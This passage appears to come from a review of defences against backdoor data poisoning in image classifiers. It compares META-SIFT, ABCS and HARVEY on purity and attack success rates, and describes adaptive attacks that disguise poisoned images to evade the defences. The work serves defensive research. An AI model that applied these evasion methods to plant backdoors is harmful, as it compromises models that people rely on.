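Zeng and colleagues also ran published defences with three kinds of base set: one known to be clean, one drawn at random from the poisoned data, and one selected by META-SIFT. The figures below are averages over five attacks, except those for MNTD, which are averages over two.

| Defence | Measure | Known clean | Random | META-SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
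| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 97.8% | 31.0% | 96.7% |
| MNTD | AUC | 99.5% | 48.6% | 99.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | ASR, lower is better | 17.9% | 64.6% | 16.4% |
| I-BAU | ASR, lower is better | 11.4% | 96.1% | 6.7% |

These are good results, and they are more useful than the NCR alone because they show that the selected pictures are varied enough for these defences. The frequency detector lost the most, catching 95.4% of the poison from one attack instead of 99.99%. MW-Net, which trains a model despite wrong labels, also did about as well with META-SIFT's selection as with a clean set. So did FaMUS, a faster method of the same type.

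To explain the slight improvement in backdoor removal, Zeng and colleagues examined the triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed. They added these triggers to clean pictures and measured the loss, where a lower loss means a more effective trigger. Over five runs, the average loss was 0.277 for triggers reconstructed using META-SIFT's selection and 0.332 for those reconstructed using random clean pictures. This fits the idea that META-SIFT selects unusually consistent pictures, although the researchers could not confirm this by looking at the selected pictures.

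A defender who uses META-SIFT on a new dataset has to choose its settings without knowing which pictures are poisoned. In the artifact appendix, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the defender apply the Narcissus backdoor to 10% of the data, adjust the settings until none of this planted poison is selected, and then use the same settings on the original dataset. They chose Narcissus because it was the stealthiest effective attack they had found.

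This is a clever way to get some known examples of poison. It can show that a group of settings fails, but passing is only moderate evidence that the settings will work, because the real attacker may have used a quite different kind of poison. Several detectors in the previous section excluded one kind while selecting another.

Zeng and colleagues ran all of these purity tests themselves. Han and colleagues tested META-SIFT independently but measured only how well it removes poison, so their test doesn't confirm or contradict the purity results.

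### Keeping the pictures a model is unsure about

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (ICML 2026) describes ABCS, a method that assumes models learn poisoned pictures unusually fast. To select clean pictures, it therefore keeps those about which a model stays uncertain for a long time.

ABCS measures uncertainty by entropy,

*H*(*x*) = −Σ *p*_c log *p*_c,

where *p*_c is the probability that the model gives to class *c*. If a model with ten classes is 98% sure that a picture shows a dog and divides the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.14. If it gives 50% to "dog", 40% to "cat" and 10% to "deer", the entropy is about 0.94.

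Entropy measured after a single epoch (one pass through the data) was unreliable. When the researchers used it to select the most uncertain 40% of pictures, the selection sometimes contained little poison but more often contained a lot. The problem got worse late in training, when the model had become certain about most of the clean pictures too. Averaging the entropy over many epochs made the selections much more stable.

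The full method first trains a model on all the data for ten epochs. It then counts how many pictures have higher entropy than the average correctly classified picture, and this number becomes the size of the selection. Over the next 40 epochs, it records the entropy of every picture, rescaled so that the values in each epoch run from 0 to 1. The pictures with the highest average rescaled entropy form the selection, and a new model trains on them from scratch.

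In each of the 40 epochs, ABCS trains the model on all the data, then briefly on the pictures it is least certain about, with deliberately vague labels. On CIFAR-10, the target for a dog becomes 19% "dog" and 9% for each of the other nine classes. This extra step widens the gap between clean and poisoned pictures because it makes the model less certain about these mostly clean pictures, while its response to the trigger should remain largely intact. The step was especially useful against WaNet, a backdoor that slightly warps each picture, because models learn this backdoor more slowly.

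ABCS and META-SIFT can both leave out clean pictures, but probably different ones. The table shows the expected results for four pictures labelled "dog".

| Picture | META-SIFT | ABCS |
|---|---|---|
| A clear, ordinary dog | Keeps it | Leaves it out |
| A genuine dog that looks like a cat | Leaves it out | Keeps it |
| A cat with a flipped label | Leaves it out | Probably keeps it |
| A truck with an easily learned trigger | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

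The third row describes a serious weakness of ABCS as a general sifting method. Entropy depends only on the model's prediction, not the label. A model trained on many cats labelled "dog" may well split its prediction between the two classes, which gives the mislabelled cats a high entropy. The paper tests ABCS only against backdoors, so it doesn't measure this effect.

Against eight backdoor attacks, ABCS selected about 55% of CIFAR-10, and at most 0.54% of each selection was poisoned. For four of the attacks, including BadNets, the contamination was 0.00% to two decimal places, or no more than about one poisoned picture among roughly 27,000. Any smaller base set taken from the same selection would contain at most that one picture. META-SIFT's largest pure selection with five Sifters was far smaller against a similar BadNets attack, although each Sifter trains for two epochs and ABCS trains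 for 50 before selecting.

Models trained on the selections had an average ASR of 1.84%. The highest ASR was 5.71%, against Adaptive Blend. The models' average accuracy was 94.38%, compared with 94.41% for models trained on the full poisoned dataset. ABCS chose a smaller share of GTSRB's traffic signs, about 33% against one attack, and a larger share of Tiny ImageNet, about 82%. The researchers ran all the comparisons themselves, using the rival defences' default settings.

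### Trying to keep everything clean

Zhao and Wressnegger had previously tried to find all the clean data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) describes HARVEY, a method that trains a model to recognise poison. They reason that a backdoor is easier to learn than the normal task, so a model that specialises in the backdoor should be easier to train than one that specialises in clean data.

HARVEY first trains a model in the usual way and treats the half of the pictures with the lowest loss as suspects. It then trains a new model over several rounds. In each round, the model learns the suspects and unlearns the other pictures, which makes it better at recognising the backdoor and worse at everything else. HARVEY then uses this model to choose a new list of suspects.

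Zhao and Wressnegger argue that the best loss for this division is *C*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the picture's label and *C* is a constant. The usual loss is −log *p*. Both losses fall as *p* rises, so they put the pictures in the same order, and the choice between them makes no difference if the defender is selecting a fixed number of pictures. *C*(1 − *p*) is useful only for setting a cut-off, because a loss of *C*/2 always corresponds to *p* = 0.5.

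A model that specialises in the backdoor also flags most of the clean pictures in the target class as poison. HARVEY recovers these pictures using the model from the first round, which retains some information about normal pictures. This step would matter even more for a base set. In the running example, the defender needs clean dogs above all, and those are the pictures that are hardest for HARVEY to separate from poison.

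Zhao and Wressnegger originally tested HARVEY against six attacks and report an ASR below 2% in the worst case. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* repeats five of those attacks and adds three more. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY again did well against the five, with an ASR of at most about 2%. Against a backdoor with a smooth trigger, the average ASR was 40% with a standard deviation of 51 points, so the defence worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others. Against Adaptive Blend, the average was 75%. On the traffic signs, the ASR stayed above 96% for both attacks.

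These failures are credible because researchers have little reason to make their own earlier method look bad. The failures also show how much a claim of near-perfect defence depends on which attacks are tested. ABCS did far better on the longer list of attacks, but it uses a different score and also selects a smaller set, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

### What an attacker has to achieve

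Attackers who know about a defence can design their poison to evade it. Whether sifting is harder to evade than removal depends on how many clean pictures the poison has to outrank.

In the running example, the dog class contains 5,000 clean pictures and 2,500 poisoned ones. Suppose the defender removes the 3,000 with the highest outlier scores. To be among the 4,500 that remain, a poisoned picture must score lower than at least 501 of the clean pictures, or 10% of them. To enter a base set of the 100 lowest-scoring pictures, it must score lower than at least 4,901 of them, or 98%.

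This gives sifting a real advantage, but there are two reasons to be careful about it.

If each of the 2,500 poisoned pictures had an independent one in 1,000 chance of entering the base set, at least one would get in 92% of the time, and one was enough to disable the frequency detector. By contrast, more than one poisoned picture usually has to survive removal for a backdoor to keep working.

A high bar also doesn't keep poison out if poison scores better than clean data. The reconstructed-centre detector selected 100 poisoned dogs out of 100 under the Narcissus attack, even though Narcissus wasn't designed to evade it. The argument that poison must beat 98% of clean pictures is reassuring only if poison can't easily score better than clean data.

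In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that attackers can get past outlier removal. They assumed an attacker who takes the detector into account, and tested detectors based on nearest neighbours, training loss and directions of variation. Adding 3% poison raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% despite the removal. They measured the damage after removal, so the results don't directly show how much poison would enter a small base set. But they used poisoned points that were close together, like the dense cluster in the masking example, and such points could have some of the lowest outlier scores when the score is based on distance to neighbours.

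### Attacks on META-SIFT

Zeng and colleagues tested their own method, META-SIFT, against an attacker who has all the training data and knows exactly how the method works. Besides making poison the majority, they tested two ways of disguising poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10. One gave the pictures a low loss on a model trained on clean data, and the other gave them a high weight from already trained Sifters. With a budget of 1,000 pictures, META-SIFT had an NCR of 0% in every test of the disguises. The table shows how well each attack worked on a model trained without a defence.

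| Attack | Original ASR | ASR with low-loss disguise | ASR with high-weight disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, cat to dog | 27.6% | 6.4% | 45.7% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| BadNets | 95.8% | 88.9% | 91.6% |

The disguises made the Narcissus attack ineffective, so keeping its poison out of the base set is weak evidence for META-SIFT. BadNets provides the best evidence because the disguised attack worked nearly as well as before, and META-SIFT still selected none of its poison.

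The low-loss disguise reduced the average loss of the poisoned pictures from 5.135 to 0.0015, close to that of clean data. META-SIFT still worked, even though its premise, that a model trained on clean data has a high loss on poison, was false here. Zeng and colleagues attribute its robustness partly to the shift in distribution that every attack causes, but this result suggests that the shift in loss can't be the whole explanation. The random alterations may have disrupted the disguise, as they probably do with an ordinary trigger.

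The other disguise fooled the existing Sifters, which would have chosen only poison for the target class. But the defender trains new Sifters on whatever data the attacker supplies, and those selected no poison. An attacker could then adapt to the new Sifters, but Zeng and colleagues don't report trying this. They describe how to design a successful attack as an open question. They also built the defence, so they had less reason than a real attacker to keep trying until an attack worked.

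### Attacks on selection by uncertainty

ABCS should be easier to get past, because it keeps more than half of CIFAR-10. To be kept, a poisoned picture only has to be more uncertain than a little under half of the dataset, rather than 98% of the clean pictures.

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (ABCS) reports five kinds of adaptive attack, all run by the defence's designers. The attacker knows how ABCS works and usually tries to keep the model uncertain about the poisoned images. In four of the five, the highest reported attack success rate (ASR) with ABCS was 11.7%. In one of these four, the attacker had removed the more redundant clean images from the dataset. Under WaNet, 1.4% of the selection was poisoned, but the ASR was only 4.4%. That purity is good enough for training a model, but perhaps not for a base set.

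The remaining attack made the poison itself harder to learn. Its strongest form had an ASR of 30% despite ABCS when the trigger was different for every picture. Without a defence, the same attack had an ASR of 71%, compared with nearly 100% for the original version. Its mildest form reached an ASR of at most 14% with ABCS.

These figures illustrate a trade-off for the attacker. ABCS detects the poison because models learn the backdoor easily, so a backdoor that is harder to learn is harder to detect, but it is also less reliable. The trade-off doesn't guarantee safety, since an ASR of 30% may be enough for an attacker who can try several times. It also applies only to poison that has to teach the model something. An attacker who wants only to contaminate a base set could use pictures that are uncertain for any reason.

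A separate group, Qi, Xie and colleagues, introduced Adaptive Blend in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023) to challenge detectors that expect poison to be separate from clean data in a network's features. In the ABCS experiments, the attack had an ASR above 50% against each of the five rival defences on CIFAR-10, GTSRB or both. Two of those defences did well on one dataset and failed on the other. The attack's ASR was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on GTSRB against ABL, and 6% and 80% against DBD.

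ABCS kept the ASR below 8% on both datasets, but it did worst against Adaptive Blend on each, and the paper acknowledges room for improvement. Adaptive Blend is not among the twelve attacks that Zeng and colleagues used, so META-SIFT's perfect results don't cover it.
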